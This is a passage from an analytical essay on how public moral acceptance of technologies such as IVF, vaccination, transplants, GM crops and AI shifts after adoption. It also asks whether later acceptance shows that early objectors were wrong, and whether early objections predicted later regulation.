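Long use may not settle opinion either, as the recent fall in acceptance of birth control suggests. Most of that fall came in a single year, when acceptance dropped from 90% in May 2025 to 83% in May 2026. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* had found no significant change between 2012, when the question was first asked, and 2025.

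Sampling error probably doesn't explain the drop. Axios' *Americans' morals hit a puritanical streak* (2026) reports that Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults, with a margin of error of four points. That margin applies to a single poll with shares near 50%. Between two polls of this size with shares near 90%, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points, and the drop was seven.

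But the change may have little to do with birth control. In the same survey, acceptance of five of the twenty items fell by six to nine points, including gambling, having a baby outside marriage and cloning animals. A record 56% of respondents also rated the country's moral values as poor. That share had risen by double digits in a year, according to Gallup's *Moral Issues*. People seem to have become harsher about morals in general, unless Gallup happened to reach an unusual group.

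The results by party are also odd. Among independents, acceptance of birth control fell by eleven points and acceptance of divorce fell by fourteen. Republicans' acceptance of divorce rose by twelve points, while the national figure for divorce barely moved. Swings like these are common in groups of a few hundred people, and some respondents may have changed which party they identify with.

A large change can also disappear within a year. Acceptance of animal cloning rose from 32% in 2017 to 40% in 2018, then fell to 31% in 2019. The rise was also larger than chance would usually produce, and it came a few months after the news of the cloned monkeys, so it may have been a real reaction that wore off. Megan Brenan, a senior editor at Gallup, told Axios that the 2026 results could be a swing of the pendulum or "a real beginning of something". It will take at least one more survey to tell which.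 Even at 83%, birth control is still the most widely accepted item on the list.

Medical testing on animals is a better example of a long-established practice losing acceptance, because the decline lasted 25 years and can't be explained by one odd survey. Almost two-thirds of Americans called such testing morally acceptable in 2001. The share dropped steadily to a little under half in 2025, and Gallup recorded a new low in 2026. Younger adults are less accepting of animal testing than older adults, so the share may keep falling as younger generations replace older ones.

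## Why does moral opinion change after adoption?

Support for GM food fell in Spain while farmers there were growing GM maize, and approval of IVF rose in Australia while clinics were treating more couples. Adoption therefore has no fixed effect on moral opinion. It brings other changes, such as visible benefits, scandals and new laws, which move opinion in different directions.

### Do users come to approve, or do approvers go first?

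People who use a technology usually view it more favorably than people who don't, as the internet surveys of 1995 found. Using it may have persuaded them, or they may have started early because they already approved. A third factor, such as youth or education, may also have led them both to approve and to start early.

The order in which people adopt a technology can make opinion seem to change when it hasn't. Suppose ten people in a town use a new technology and nine approve of it. Forty more start using it later, and twenty of those approve. Approval among users has dropped from 90% to 58%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

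People's moral attitudes toward AI predict how much they later use it. For a newer version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 and 573 days to do a task in which AI could help them. Participants who had scored one standard deviation higher on treating AI as a matter of right and wrong used it 42% less.

To isolate the effect of use, researchers have to assign it at random. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this in July 2023 with 1,041 British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They asked about half to use ChatGPT for three tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work, and told the rest to do them without it. Afterwards, those who had used it were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to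 humanity or to want the government to limit it. The researchers asked these questions straight after the tasks, so the effect may have faded within days.

Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025), in *Use matters*, found a similar effect in a laboratory, where three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT raised acceptance of AI. The effect was largest when people explored the system with guidance and had no practical task.

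Studies that follow people for longer have more mixed results. Shi, Fang and colleagues (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026) had 981 people talk to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose an AI over a human for a personal matter rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, but conversations on assigned non-personal topics produced no such shift. The shift was in what people wanted, and someone can want to confide in an AI while thinking it is a bad idea.

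*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, while their average scores fell from 3.84 to 3.65 for positive attitudes and from 3.45 to 3.17 for negative attitudes. They seem to have become more indifferent to AI as they relied on it more. The study didn't assign anyone to use AI, so it can't show that use caused the change in attitudes.

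*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) surveyed the same state transport employees before they got the AI assistant Copilot and again in the eighth week. This design is close to ideal, but the researchers reworded the questions from expected to actual use, so the two sets of answers are not strictly comparable.

People's opinion of a technology may change less when it is used on them than when they use it themselves. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment with about 1,500 American online workers, in which either an algorithm or a human manager decided who got the better-paid task. Workers managed by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, but they were no more or less willing than those managed by a human to let algorithms make government decisions.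 Reading favourable expert comments about AI did make workers slightly more willing.

Trying a technology can raise a person's approval of it by a few points, at least briefly. National approval can still fall, since many people first encounter a new technology in the news. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared Swiss surveys from early 2022 and mid-2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The share calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%.

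### A benefit that people can see

When people hear that a technology has helped a particular person without harming them, they have some reason to think the benefit is real and the danger avoidable. Sympathy for that person may also make it awkward to say that nobody should have helped them. Just after Louise Brown's birth, far more American women wanted IVF to be available to infertile couples than said they approved of it.

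This evidence is indirect because nobody randomly assigned which women heard about a happy couple. In the ChatGPT experiment, researchers controlled exposure, and the respondents themselves visibly benefited.

IVF fits this mechanism well, but Golden Rice fits it badly. The children the rice could save from blindness are easy to picture, yet a court revoked its permit. Supporters of the mechanism can reply that the benefit is hypothetical until many children have eaten the rice.

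With vaccination, by contrast, parents can't see the benefit, because they never see the case of measles that the vaccine prevented. The benefit becomes visible again when a disease returns, which would explain why Londoners rushed to the vaccination stations in Marylebone in 1894.

### Expected losses

In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016) argues that people often oppose a technology because they expect to lose by it. The book covers nine controversies, from coffee to genetically engineered salmon. Many of the disputes were about morals, health or the environment, but Juma thinks that unacknowledged economic interests often motivated them. People resist most when they expect the benefits to go to a small group and the risks to everyone else.

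Juma says that American laws on making, labelling and selling margarine were meant to block the product, though they looked like consumer protection. He told Spooner in *When people become innovation's greatest threats* that worries about mobile phones and cancer waned in Africa as the benefits became clear. GM crops stayed controversial there, partly because farmers felt excluded from developing them.

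If Juma is right, sharing a technology's gains should weaken moral objections to it, but this does not work well for objections in principle. Paul Ramsey rejected IVF although he had no income at stake. Poor farmers could grow Golden Rice without paying royalties, and some of its opponents still objected. Many opponents of GM food say that benefits would not change their minds, and *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports the same of many opponents of AI.

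In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) tested several reasons together by asking 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Perceived risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. Unnaturalness and dishonesty helped predict acceptability alongside risk and benefit, so expected gains and losses are only part of the explanation. The 91.4% figure probably overstates how well these qualities explain moral judgement, because people who dislike a use may rate it badly on everything.

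If Juma counts losses of identity and worldview as well as income and power, almost any objection becomes a fear of loss, and no case could count against his theory. A Catholic who opposes discarding embryos, for example, would be defending a worldview. The narrower claim about income and power is more useful, but it explains organised opposition from industries and farmers better than it explains most people's moral views. His cases also can't show how common such motives are, because he chose technologies that people fought over. Physics World also criticises the book for concentrating on the United States.

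### Familiarity

The Conversation attributes the acceptance of IVF partly to Americans getting used to the idea of doctors manipulating embryos. Psychologists have long run experiments on what they call mere exposure, in which people see some pictures or words more often than others and then say how much they like them. Familiarity may increase liking because new things make people wary until nothing bad happens, or because familiar things are easier for the mind to process, which feels pleasant.

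Repeated exposure does make people like things more, but the effect is limited. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 results from 81 articles and found that liking rises with repetition up to a point and then falls. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) showed people some items nine times and others three times, once or never. Repetition increased liking but also made opinions more extreme. They argue that these two effects reinforce each other for things people already like and partly cancel out for things they dislike. In *Mere Exposure Makes Negative Pictures Less Likeable*, a small experiment with 115 participants, Pestonji-Dixon and Graf (2018) found that people rated unpleasant pictures as more repulsive if they had already seen them too briefly to notice. Somebody who starts out disgusted by GM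 food may therefore not warm to it through exposure alone.

Liking a picture is also very different from judging a practice permissible. Experiments on wrongdoing test moral judgment more directly. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, *The Moral Repetition Effect* found that people judged a misdeed less harshly when they had read about it before. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested this in daily life by texting 607 Americans headlines about corporate misconduct for 15 days. On a 0-to-100 scale of how unethical the misdeeds were, participants rated repeated ones 79.40 and new ones 80.85, so they condemned both almost equally. Reduced anger seems to explain much of the effect.

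Danish opinion of organ donation fits the familiarity account, since approval grew during the decades when transplants became routine. Social media doesn't fit, since most Americans thought it was bad for the country even after years of daily use.

### Growing up with a technology

People may also judge a technology by whether it was part of the world they were born into. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies of this idea with 2,454 American adults. In their experiment, they described aerogel, a little-known ultralight material, and varied the date of its invention. A participant born in 1982, for example, would read that aerogel dated from either 1967 or 1997 (Wu, 2025, *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher*). People rated its effect on society more favourably when they thought it was invented before they were born.

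In the other three studies, which covered real technologies, participants' age when a technology appeared strongly predicted their attitude to it. These studies are weaker evidence because old technologies that are still around tend to be the ones that worked, so people may have good reasons to prefer them. The aerogel experiment avoids this selection effect, but the material was harmless, and participants judged its impact rather than whether using it was wrong.

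Experience with a technology may matter too. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (Protzko and Schooler, 2023) found that people who have used a technology themselves are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young.

Radio fits this pattern, since the dramas that alarmed a paediatrician in 1941 no longer worry parents. But nearly all American parents who now delay the MMR vaccine were born after measles vaccination began, and growing up with it has not made them trust it.

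If people do favour what they grew up with, that preference will spread gradually as younger generations replace older ones. This cohort replacement may account for as much as half of the rise in American approval of IVF between polls in 1978 and 2024. But it doesn't explain why young people think differently in the first place, and they don't always think more favourably. In 2005, young Europeans were no keener on GM food than their elders.

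AI may turn out the same way. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports rising concern among young Americans, and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled most among young adults. But these young people remember life before chatbots, and Smiley and Fisher's theory makes predictions about children born now, so the findings don't contradict it.

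### Rules that forbid the most troubling uses

Some people oppose a technology mainly because of a use it might lead to. If a law credibly forbids that use, they can accept the others. This requires them to judge each use separately, as Australians did with altruistic and commercial surrogacy.

The licensing rules in Britain's embryo research law seem to have made the research more acceptable to politicians. The House of Commons backed a ban in 1985 but accepted licensed research five years later. Japan's 1997 law, which let people refuse brain death as a definition of their own death, may also have calmed opposition. Other things changed in both countries too, including the arguments people heard and the medical results, so the rules may explain only part of the change in opinion.

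European GM policy is the clearest case of strict rules failing to win public acceptance, since support for GM food kept falling in most countries while the rules were in force. Strict rules can reassure people that someone is in control, but they can also make people think there is something to fear. They are also not always necessary, since Americans came to accept IVF without a federal licensing system.

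### Scandals and other trigger events

A scandal gives people a vivid example of a harm they had thought rare or impossible, and a reason to distrust whoever was in charge. The rush to leave the American donor registry after the news about the Kentucky donor is good evidence of this, because it happened too quickly to be explained by a gradual change in values.

How long a shock affects opinion depends on what happens afterwards. Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most changes of mind are temporary suggests that the effect should fade. It did not fade after the Wada case, which left doubts that no Japanese institution settled. By contrast, acceptance of polio vaccination survived the Cutter disaster of 1955. Parents knew and feared polio, and they could see cases falling.

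Repeated news coverage may prolong belief in a false alarm. In the texting experiment by Pillai and colleagues, people rated only false headlines, and repetition made the headlines more believable and slightly less shocking. If vaccine scares work the same way, parents could keep believing in a danger after their outrage has passed.

### Compulsion

People who would have accepted a technology voluntarily may object when the state requires it. They object to the law, but this brings them into contact with campaigners who think the technology itself is harmful, and some may come to agree. This fits the anti-vaccination leagues of Victorian England, whose main grievance eased once the conscience clause let parents opt out.

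Experiments that gave people an AI they had not chosen show a milder effect. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute conversation. Participants rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen the AI. Being denied their choice made the experience worse, but those who had wanted a human and got an AI still became more willing to choose an AI in future. However, participants faced no threat of a fine, and a five-minute conversation is much less intrusive than an injection for one's child.

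Compulsion doesn't always cause a backlash, since American Democrats' support for school vaccine requirements held steady through the COVID-19 mandates.

### Partisan sorting

Once party leaders take sides on a technology, their supporters may adopt the party's view as part of their own identity. People who already hold that view may also switch to that party. Both processes widen the gap between parties, but only the first changes anyone's opinion of the technology. National support for requiring the MMR vaccine for school fell along with Republican support, so some people must have changed their minds.

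This has mostly not happened with IVF in the United States. Although IVF raises the same question about embryos as the abortion debate, most Republicans wanted to protect access to IVF in 2024.

Opinion on AI may or may not divide along political lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides. Yotam Margalit, who worked on the experiment with algorithmic managers, told King's College London that there is still a chance, "perhaps only a temporary one", to build support for AI rules across the political spectrum.

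### Costs that appear only at scale

Some harms are too small or too spread out to notice until millions of people use a technology. One student with a Facebook account in 2004 had little effect on anyone else, but a teenager today can lose friends by staying off social media. Early users can't report these harms, so objections come late, and even satisfied users may share them. American internet users, for example, were more likely to call the internet good for themselves than good for society.

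Haslberger and colleagues found a similar split in their experiment. People who had just used ChatGPT were no more worried about their own jobs than the control group, but they were more supportive of government retraining programmes. The researchers think these people expected to gain personally and worried about disruption for others. If so, favourable experience with a technology can increase demand for policies to deal with its effects.

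The hardest moral question about heart transplants, by contrast, was whether the donor was dead. That question arose with the first operation and did not depend on how many followed.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each mechanism has affected opinion of the five technologies.

| Mechanism | IVF | Vaccination | Organ transplants | GM crops | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible benefit | Probably large | Weakens as disease becomes rare | Probably large once patients survived | Small, as shoppers gain little | Large for personal use |
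| Familiarity | Possible in Australia | Did not prevent decline | Possible in Denmark | No sign | No sign for social media |
| Preference for what already exists | Possible | Did not prevent decline | Untested | Untested | Too early to tell |
| Cohort replacement | Up to half of the American rise | Too slow for the recent fall | Unknown | No sign by 2005 | Too slow for the fall of 2014–2018 |
| Rules against troubling uses | Possible in Britain | Exemptions eased conflict | Probable in Japan | No sign in the EU | Too early to tell |
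| Trigger events | Favourable, in 1978 | Sharp falls in uptake, some temporary | Long-lasting in Japan | Less important than campaigns | Small in 1995 |
| Compulsion | None | Probable, mainly against the laws | Presumed consent is less popular than donation | Resentment of unlabelled food | Little |
| Partisan sorting | Small so far | Large in the United States since 2019 | Little evidence | Little evidence | Little evidence |
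| Costs at scale | Stores of unused embryos | Rare side effects, real or supposed | Small | Small, as opposition came early | Probably large for social media |

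## Does later acceptance show that early objectors were wrong?

Moral opinion can change for reasons unrelated to whether the original objection was sound, such as repetition or the arrival of a generation that grew up with the technology. Yet people who retell the story of IVF or smallpox vaccination usually mean that the critics were wrong, not just that opinion changed.

### The missing premise

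Majority acceptance of a practice today does not by itself show that its early critics were wrong. If it did, critics of medical testing on animals would have been wrong in 2001, when most Americans accepted it, but right today, when only a minority do.

The argument that later acceptance shows early objectors were wrong depends on a further premise, that people changed their minds because they learned something relevant to the objection. Acceptance is weaker evidence the more often people also come to accept practices that are wrong. In an invented example, someone thinks an objection has a 50% chance of being sound, and people come to accept 80% of the practices whose critics were mistaken and 20% of those whose critics were right. Learning that people accept this practice should then lower the chance that the objection is sound to 20%. If people instead accept 70% of the practices whose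 critics were right, the chance should fall only to about 47%.

Judging the past by present views can also create an illusion of progress. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *moral progress vs the simple passage of time* points out that even morals that drifted at random would seem to have improved. In a random walk, the typical distance from the end point is proportional to the square root of the number of steps left. Halfway through a walk of 10,000 steps, a society's views would typically be about 71% as far from its final views as they were at the start, and with 100 steps left they would be 10% as far. People at the end would think their ancestors had been slowly approaching the truth.

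The commenter believes that we can't conclude from the appearance of progress that morals change for the better, not that they change at random. The original poster replied that particular changes, such as the acceptance of homosexuality, can still be progress. That seems right, but we need reasons for calling them progress other than that they came later.

### Kass on repugnance

The best-known case for distrusting later acceptance is *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), which expands a 1997 essay against human cloning. Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though "not always for the better". But he thinks people often know that an act is wrong without being able to explain fully why. His examples include eating human flesh, and incest between father and daughter even if both consent. He argues that people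 are not mistaken to feel horror at these acts, and that an explanation of incest that mentioned only the genetic risks of inbreeding would miss the point. He therefore treats widespread revulsion as some evidence that a practice violates something valuable, and thinks anyone who dismisses it as timidity must justify doing so.

Kass also explains how revulsion could fade without anyone answering it. He says films, jokes and the routine use of IVF and surrogacy had made people more receptive to the idea of cloning, and he quotes Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov saying that "man gets used to everything". If so, people would come to accept a widespread practice whether or not it was wrong, and polls taken afterwards would be little evidence of who had been right.

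People who don't oppose cloning can share this starting point. A blogger at Econlib, an economics site, who responded to Kass's essay in 2009, also thinks that moral theories should begin with simple concrete cases. But revulsion has a poor record as a moral guide. Many white Americans once felt it at interracial marriage. Kass says that repugnance is wise "in crucial cases", but people can't tell from the feeling alone which cases are crucial. He denies that cloning repels people because it is new, but revulsion at something strange may feel the same as revulsion at something wrong.

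He defends the feeling by arguing that a cloned child could not consent to the experiment, would grow up being compared with the person copied, and would be the product of someone else's design. These may be good reasons, but the argument then rests mostly on them, and the revulsion adds little.

If widespread revulsion is evidence that a practice is wrong, widespread calm should be evidence that it is not. Kass can reply that people are calm because they have grown used to the practice, but a defender of cloning can just as easily say that people are revolted because it is unfamiliar. Both need to explain what caused the feeling.

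Kass's reply to the argument from precedent is stronger. The law professor John Robertson had argued that cloning is no great step, because people already have children by artificial means and already select against genetic disease. Kass answers that critics of donor insemination and IVF had warned that the principles behind them would one day justify cloning, and that defenders had promised to draw a line. Now people were citing the accepted practice to justify the next one. Someone sure that cloning is wrong could just as well conclude that accepting the earlier practice was the mistake.

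### Three objections to IVF, fifty years on

Whether later events count against an objection depends on what the objection claimed. Many early critics of IVF predicted widespread harm to the children, which did not happen. IVF babies are born early more often than other babies, partly because clinics used to transfer several embryos at once and so produced many twins, but the great majority are healthy.

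These critics were wrong about the facts, but they may still have been right to object in 1971, when nobody knew whether the children would be healthy. Risking someone else's health can be wrong even if no harm results. Kass makes the same objection to cloning and concludes that nobody can ethically find out whether it works.

A prediction that turned out wrong may also have been reasonable given the technology at the time. In 1976 a practitioner wrote to the American Journal of Public Health to ask for laws limiting "potentially dangerous" home pregnancy tests, and other doctors worried that women would misread the results. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) calls this worry "somewhat warranted" because the first kits were complicated to use.

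Another early objection to IVF was a prediction that largely came true. In 1972 Kass argued that making babies without sex would undermine the support that biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. Single women and same-sex couples now have children through fertility clinics, and Gallup has found Americans growing more accepting of divorce and of sex outside marriage. IVF can't be the main cause of these changes, and Kass also blames the pill, feminism and divorce. Most people no longer seem troubled by them. Kass complained that by the late 1990s anyone who defended stable, monogamous marriage risked giving offence.

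Today's tolerance would be odd evidence against him, since he predicted that support for marriage would weaken. He and his opponents can agree on what happened, but they disagree about whether it was a loss.

A third objection, from Kass, is that separating procreation from sex, love and intimacy is dehumanising "no matter how good the product". This is not a prediction, so healthy children, contented parents and poll results could not refute it.

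People can still argue against Kass's appeal to nature. A friend asked him to imagine that humans naturally reproduced without sex, and that sexual reproduction was the new technology. Would he then have to defend asexual reproduction because it was natural? Kass replied that human life, and even higher animal life, could not have existed without sex. That may be true, but it rejects the premise of the thought experiment and leaves open whether a way of reproducing gets its moral weight from being natural.

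### How technologies change the standards used to judge them

Technomoral change is philosophers' term for the way technologies alter the moral beliefs of the people who live with them. Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink set out an influential version of the idea in 2009. On their account, most morality is routine that people follow without noticing. When a new technology upsets a routine, people argue about it and may settle into a new one, which they again stop noticing. In *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* (2015), Swierstra argues that these "soft" impacts are morally ambiguous largely because technology also changes the standards people use to judge them.

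*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) describes six ways technology can change morality. A technology can add options, make a choice easier or harder, make new relationships possible, change what people in a relationship expect of each other, shift power between them, or change how people perceive a situation.

Contraception mainly made sex less risky. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that it cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%. That removed one reason for the taboo on sex outside marriage, and the taboo weakened. Mobile phones had a similar effect on a smaller scale. People who were out of the house once needed no excuse for being unreachable, and now they often do. Danaher and Sætra stress that they are describing what people believe to be right, which may differ from what is right.

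Nickel and colleagues think that a change of routine doesn't explain why some technologies are so unsettling. They point to moral uncertainty, in which people don't know which values apply to their situation, and to moral inquiry, in which a community looks for an answer that its members can share. They study three cases:

- **The home pregnancy test.** It let a woman learn that she was pregnant before her doctor did. Health officials, advice books and women's magazines linked its users with promiscuity, and many women went to another town to buy one. As the reproductive rights movement succeeded, people began to praise the same purchase as a woman taking charge of her own body.
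- **The pill.** Staff and students at a Californian university were unsure whether the campus clinic should provide it. Some doctors denied that it was medical treatment, since women took it for social reasons.
- **Brain death.** The ventilator left doctors unsure how to treat some comatose patients, and in 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He left the definition of death to the doctors, and two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from what he said.

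These episodes changed people's concepts as well as their opinions. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, gives "brain death" and "reproductive autonomy" as examples of concepts whose moral implications developed alongside new medical technology. People who are asked today whether the pill was a good thing may well be right about it, but they aren't independent judges, because the pill helped to form their idea of sexual morality.

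### Learning, or getting used to it

An optimist can see later acceptance as moral learning. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good, so that new information or experience can justify changing them. Nobody in 1960 had lived in a society with cheap and reliable contraception, and people may have since learned that the old rules protected less than they had thought. But Van de Poel allows that a change in values can also be moral regress, neutral, or too hard to judge.

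A pessimist will say that people adapt to technologies they can no longer avoid, and stop objecting because it is tiring and achieves little. They may go along with a technology while privately disagreeing with it. Van de Poel cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's work on pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm because each wrongly thinks the others approve of it. In most of the countries she discusses, female genital cutting is more common than support for it. People's use of a technology could hide their private doubts in the same way.

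Evidence could help distinguish learning from adaptation. If people are learning, their opinion should change when they find out something relevant to the objection, and it should turn against the technology if the news is bad. Danaher and Sætra give the example of long-haul flying, which many people came to question morally once they knew what it did to the climate. If people are only adapting, exposure or a lack of alternatives should be enough to make them more accepting. This happened on a small scale in the experiment with texted headlines about corporate misconduct, where participants who saw a headline again learned nothing new but condemned the misdeed slightly less. But people don't always adapt, since most Americans still opposed GM food after years of eating it without labels.

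Rising approval is also weaker evidence that early objectors were wrong if opposition doesn't shrink, because people who learn more about a technology should include at least some former objectors who come to accept it. In Australia, approval of donating spare embryos grew, on balance, because undecided people came to approve, and opposition did not shrink. The evidence is even weaker when approval rises because younger generations replace older ones, since younger people may never have heard the objection.

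Researchers could also ask people what they would now say to the original critics. Nickel and colleagues observe that the uncertainty in their three cases eventually ended, and that people may have resolved the questions for themselves or politics may have displaced them. A poll on approval can't show which happened. On brain death, many people seem to have accepted transplants without resolving the question.

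The best evidence would come from a panel study that began before a technology arrived. Researchers would ask the same people every few years what they objected to, what they believed the facts were and whether they could realistically avoid the technology. Nobody seems to have run such a study for IVF, vaccination, transplants, GM crops or the internet.

### What a forecast of acceptance is worth

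Suppose a forecaster shows convincingly that most people will accept a technology in twenty years. If they will accept it because evidence will answer their objections, that evidence would justify the technology, and the forecaster is only guessing what it will be. If acceptance will grow because objectors get used to the technology, lose the alternatives or die, the forecast doesn't support the claim that using it is permissible or that the people who control it deserve their power. Eugene Volokh may be right that parents will choose genes for intelligence whatever they tell pollsters, but that choice could still be wrong.

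Another commenter in *moral progress vs the simple passage of time* is most suspicious of the moral changes that seem easiest to predict, because those predictions may rest on social pressure rather than on what people will conclude after thinking it through. Rini (2015) worries about people who set out to shape future moral attitudes. Those who already benefit from existing power structures would probably control the means of doing this, and they could leave later generations less willing to question harmful norms. A company that can make its product hard to avoid may be able to make its own forecast of acceptance come true.

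In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (2022), Danaher and Hopster describe eight ways expected moral change might affect what people should think now, without endorsing any of them. *Future value change* makes a more practical suggestion: look for realistic changes in values that carry substantial moral risks. On that approach, a forecast that people will stop minding constant surveillance is a reason to set limits on it now, while many people still mind it.

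## Did early moral objections predict later regulation?

People who want to limit a technology while the public still objects to it are counting on those objections becoming law. Objections to human cloning often did, but clergymen condemned Jenner's vaccine, and about fifty years later Parliament made vaccination compulsory.

Early objections could predict whether a technology will be regulated, how strictly, when, and what the rules will cover. A prediction based on them can easily be right about one of these and wrong about the others. A reader of the 1972 attacks on IVF might have expected laws to protect embryos, and Britain and Germany did pass them. But nothing in those attacks indicated that the laws would take eighteen years, or that the United States would leave its clinics largely unregulated.

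### Coding six technologies

The table codes each technology by whether someone who knew only the early moral objections could have forecast the law. "Early" means before wide use or, for human cloning, before anyone could do it. The terms for strictness come from *Assisted reproduction, the law and public attitudes*, which sorts European fertility law into four models: laissez-faire (little or no regulation), liberal (mostly professional standards), cautious (fairly detailed legislation) and prohibitive (mainly bans and punishments).

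| Technology | Whether there would be regulation | How strict | When | What about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | Yes: Britain and Germany passed laws, and the US restricted funding | No: the law ranged from nearly laissez-faire in the US to prohibitive in Germany | No: criticism was strong by 1972, but both laws came in 1990 | Partly: the laws protected embryos, but healthy births did more to answer the commonest worry, harm to the child |
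| Vaccination | No: the first English laws promoted it | No: Parliament compelled parents to accept it | No: English parents could not opt out until 1898 | Partly: objectors could eventually refuse, but the law never restricted the vaccine |
| Organ transplants | Yes: laws covered consent and the definition of death | No: American surgeons carried on, while Japan had no heart transplants for about thirty years | Partly: Kansas acted within three years of the first heart transplant, Japan after almost thirty | Yes: the hardest question was whether donors were dead, and the laws addressed it |
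| GM crops | Yes: the EU required special approval, and the US eventually required disclosure | Partly: EU law was strict, but American law was not | Partly: the EU's first rules came before most of the public opposition, its moratorium soon after | Partly: labels and safety reviews met some objections, but not the one about unnaturalness |
| Internet | Yes: Congress passed a law in 1996 | No: the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecency, and platforms gained protection from lawsuits | Partly: Congress acted within a year of the cyberporn scare, but the Court did not uphold age checks until 2025 | Partly: the laws dealt with children and pornography, but the worries about social media came later |
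| Human cloning | Partly: over fifty countries had bans by 2007, but most had none | Yes: the laws banned it outright | Yes: many came soon after Dolly the sheep | Yes: they banned what people objected to |

Early objections predicted what laws would be about more reliably than how strict they would be. Four of the six technologies have a "no" for strictness, while none has a "no" for subject matter (the last column).

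These codes are judgements, and hindsight makes some of them too generous. LeRoy Walters found twelve issues in the early literature on IVF, so almost any fertility law would have addressed at least one of them. A fair test would require someone to predict, before the law existed, which objection would matter.

A "yes" in the first column is also weak evidence that moral objections make regulation more likely. Governments regulate lifts, cars and aeroplanes, though few people think it wrong to use them. To test the link, we would need to compare technologies that attracted moral objections with similar ones that did not, and all six of these attracted them.

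Six cases are too few to estimate reliably how often early moral objections predict regulation. The objections clearly predicted whether there would be regulation in four of the six. If the cases were a random sample, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 22% to 96%. But they are not a random sample, because they are famous partly for having been controversial. They are also not fully independent. Germany's Embryo Protection Act, for example, covers both IVF and human cloning, so a single parliamentary decision counts in two cases.

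### Similar objections, different laws

Comparing countries is more informative, because the technology stays the same. Rothmayr (2006), in *Explaining Restrictive ART Policies in Switzerland and Germany*, traces how two countries came to restrict fertility treatment much more than Britain did. (ART stands for assisted reproductive technology.)

In Germany, the Protestant and Catholic churches and much of the left opposed IVF. The Greens wanted to ban it completely because they feared it would lead to eugenics, and doctors' role under the Nazis had left them suspicious of medical science. The Social Democrats would have allowed IVF but wanted more restrictions than the government did. The conservative-led government's proposal was very strict, but it was the most permissive of the main parties' proposals, despite the conservatives' opposition to abortion.

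A 1975 ruling on abortion also shaped the debate. Germany's Constitutional Court had decided that the constitution's protection of life and human dignity applied to the embryo after implantation. Most legal experts in the IVF debate thought this protection applied from fertilisation. Once they had framed the issue that way, the justice ministry took charge of the law, and medical researchers had few allies. The researchers had asked to be allowed to study embryos for up to fourteen days. Britain adopted that limit in the same year that Germany banned such research.

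In Switzerland, by contrast, judges ruled out the strictest laws against IVF. Ten of the 26 cantons made their own rules on fertility treatment in the 1980s, and three of them (Glarus, St. Gallen and Basel-City) prohibited almost all of it, including IVF. Critics of IVF therefore got very different laws depending on their canton. In 1989 the Federal Supreme Court ruled St. Gallen's blanket bans unconstitutional, and it later ruled similarly on Basel-City's.

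The strength of objections still mattered. In polls, German-speaking Swiss were more critical of reproductive technology than French speakers, and campaigners in the German-speaking part launched both national initiatives to restrict it. But infertile patients barely organised in either country, so politicians heard much more from people who feared the technology than from people who wanted to use it. Someone reading the letters pages and polls of the time could not have told how much this lack of organisation mattered.

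Americans objected almost unanimously to cloning people, far more widely than they had objected to IVF. Disagreement about cloning embryos for research still prevented a federal ban, because the law would have affected that use too.

### What comparisons of many countries have found

Varone, Rothmayr Allison and Montpetit (2006), in *Regulating biomedicine in Europe and North America*, used qualitative comparative analysis to compare fertility law in eleven countries. They coded each country on conditions including party politics, whether doctors regulated themselves, how far interest groups mobilised, how many institutions took part and whether the political system required power-sharing. They then looked for combinations of conditions shared by countries with the same outcome. They found that no single condition explained the laws, and that the preferences of the groups involved mattered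 only in combination with the rules under which they made decisions.

They also distinguished four ways countries made fertility policy: the government mostly avoided deciding, an elite decided, the parties accommodated each other, or groups mobilised and the government consulted them. A moral objection presumably has a much better chance of becoming law where the government consults mobilised groups than where it mostly avoids deciding.

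This method is well suited to studying causes that work together, but eleven countries can show at most eleven combinations of conditions. If there are five conditions, each present or absent, 32 combinations are possible.

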